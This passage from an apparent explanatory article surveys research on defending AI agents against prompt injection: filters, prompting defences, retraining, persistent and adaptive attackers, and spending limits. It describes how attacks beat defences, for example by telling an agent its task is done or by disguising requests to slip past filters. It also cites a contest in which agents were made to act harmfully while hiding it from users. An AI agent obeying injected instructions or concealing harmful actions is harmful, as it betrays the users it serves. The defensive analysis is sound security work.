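PIGuard was the most robust of the filters, but it reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful, but made almost no difference on the other three models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting offered no more robustness than an undefended model, which is a little too harsh given the GPT-5 Mini result.

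Together, the human participants beat every defence they faced. They succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

The researchers left CaMeL out because in most of the scenarios the agent plans before it sees the injection, so their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail. They don't consider such designs a complete solution, since they suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. But these limitations are different from those of a filter that stops working once the attacker adapts.

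### Does retraining work better?

Three of the twelve defences retrain the model, and they did no better than the rest. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the rate rose to 96% in these tests. Nasr and colleagues see the same problem as in early adversarial training for images, where networks trained on a fixed set of weak attacks failed against new ones.

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily solve this. He and colleagues found that agents retrained on a larger collection of prompt injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests than agents trained on a smaller one, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

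He and colleagues collected the injections with two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained the model on each collection and tried three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

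| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, trained by reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, trained by imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and the others differ by one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't always help, but weak evidence that it generally does harm.

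The likely explanation is that an attack tool rewarded for every success keeps using a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so a rephrased version of the same trick counts as new. An agent trained on thousands of these versions may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

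To test this, He and colleagues built a tool that sorts attacks by strategy and gives an extra reward for strategies it hasn't seen. Its collection of 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B was the largest and produced the most robust agents. The worst result for Qwen3-4B fell to 8 of 40 tasks with reward training and 1 of 40 with imitation. The collection's size was therefore not the problem. However, the tools also sampled tasks differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

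The full PIPETTE method adds training that teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On three models, attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Before the training, the strongest attack had succeeded on 92.5% of the tasks for one of those models.

These figures are probably optimistic. In the same experiments, the strongest attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against a small version of MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger one. The first attack may have done worse partly because it relied on a much weaker language model, and because small agents often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

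Training has also helped in commercial models. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections and rewards it for ignoring them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against a Claude Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic's browser product also uses filters, so training may not account for the whole result.

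On current evidence, good training protects better than markers or filters alone and adds almost nothing to running costs. A firm that uses a commercial model through an API benefits from its supplier's training, so it only has to decide which protections to add.

### Why one success in a hundred matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can also target many victims at once. If an email with injected instructions hijacks 1% of the assistants that read it, sending it to 10,000 assistants would hijack about 100.

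*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured how persistence affects an attacker's success. A language model attacked agents in 21 scenarios, adapting its approach after each response, while the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts. The success rate was 0% to 1% on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% after up to 15 attempts.

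Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The benchmark is therefore clearer evidence that retrying helps attackers than that adapting does. The attacking models also found different weaknesses, and three of them together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

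A model with a low average attack success rate can still be very vulnerable in particular scenarios, and attackers who can choose their target will look for those. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, at 8.3%, but attackers succeeded 60% of the time in one scenario, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. In 2025, Anthropic reported a 1% rate for its browser agent and said that it "still represents meaningful risk". According to the software company WorkOS, the attacker in that test had 100 attempts per environment. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have only about a 0.01% chance of success, far lower than 1%. However, a real attacker can send far more than 100 emails.

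### Imperfect filters or limited permissions?

The main argument for an imperfect filter is that it makes successful attacks harder to carry out. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions for one task succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, compared with 0.4% with it. But the effect was inconsistent, and against GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

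Disguising a request to evade a filter can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, disguised in the ways that two jailbreaks use to get past filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Someone seeking help with a weapon would therefore get much less reliable answers, though the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

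Filters also give the operator a record of what they flag. An attacker who needs 250 attempts leaves a longer record than one who needs nine, and the operator can use that record to block an account or improve the filter. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Willison objects that a filter makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't limit the damage it can do. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new protections had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison called the lower rate a "catastrophic failure rate" for an agent that acts without supervision. Rates have fallen a great deal since then, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

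Suppose an agent can spend €10,000, and a filter reduces the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 1%. The expected loss per attack falls from €2,000 to €100, but a successful attacker can still take the full €10,000. A spending limit of €50, enforced by ordinary software, caps the loss at €50 even if every attack succeeds. The limit also makes the agent less convenient, because it can no longer pay larger bills on its own.

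Such a limit works only if it covers the harmful action. In the WhatsApp leak, the data left through a tool the user had already approved. Limits on actions also don't stop a jailbreak meant to produce harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. The operator then has to rely on the model's training and on filters.

Users also cannot be expected to notice when an agent goes wrong. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user, and they succeeded at least once against every model. A confirmation request before a payment would interrupt such an attack, which a user who reads only the agent's final answer might never notice.
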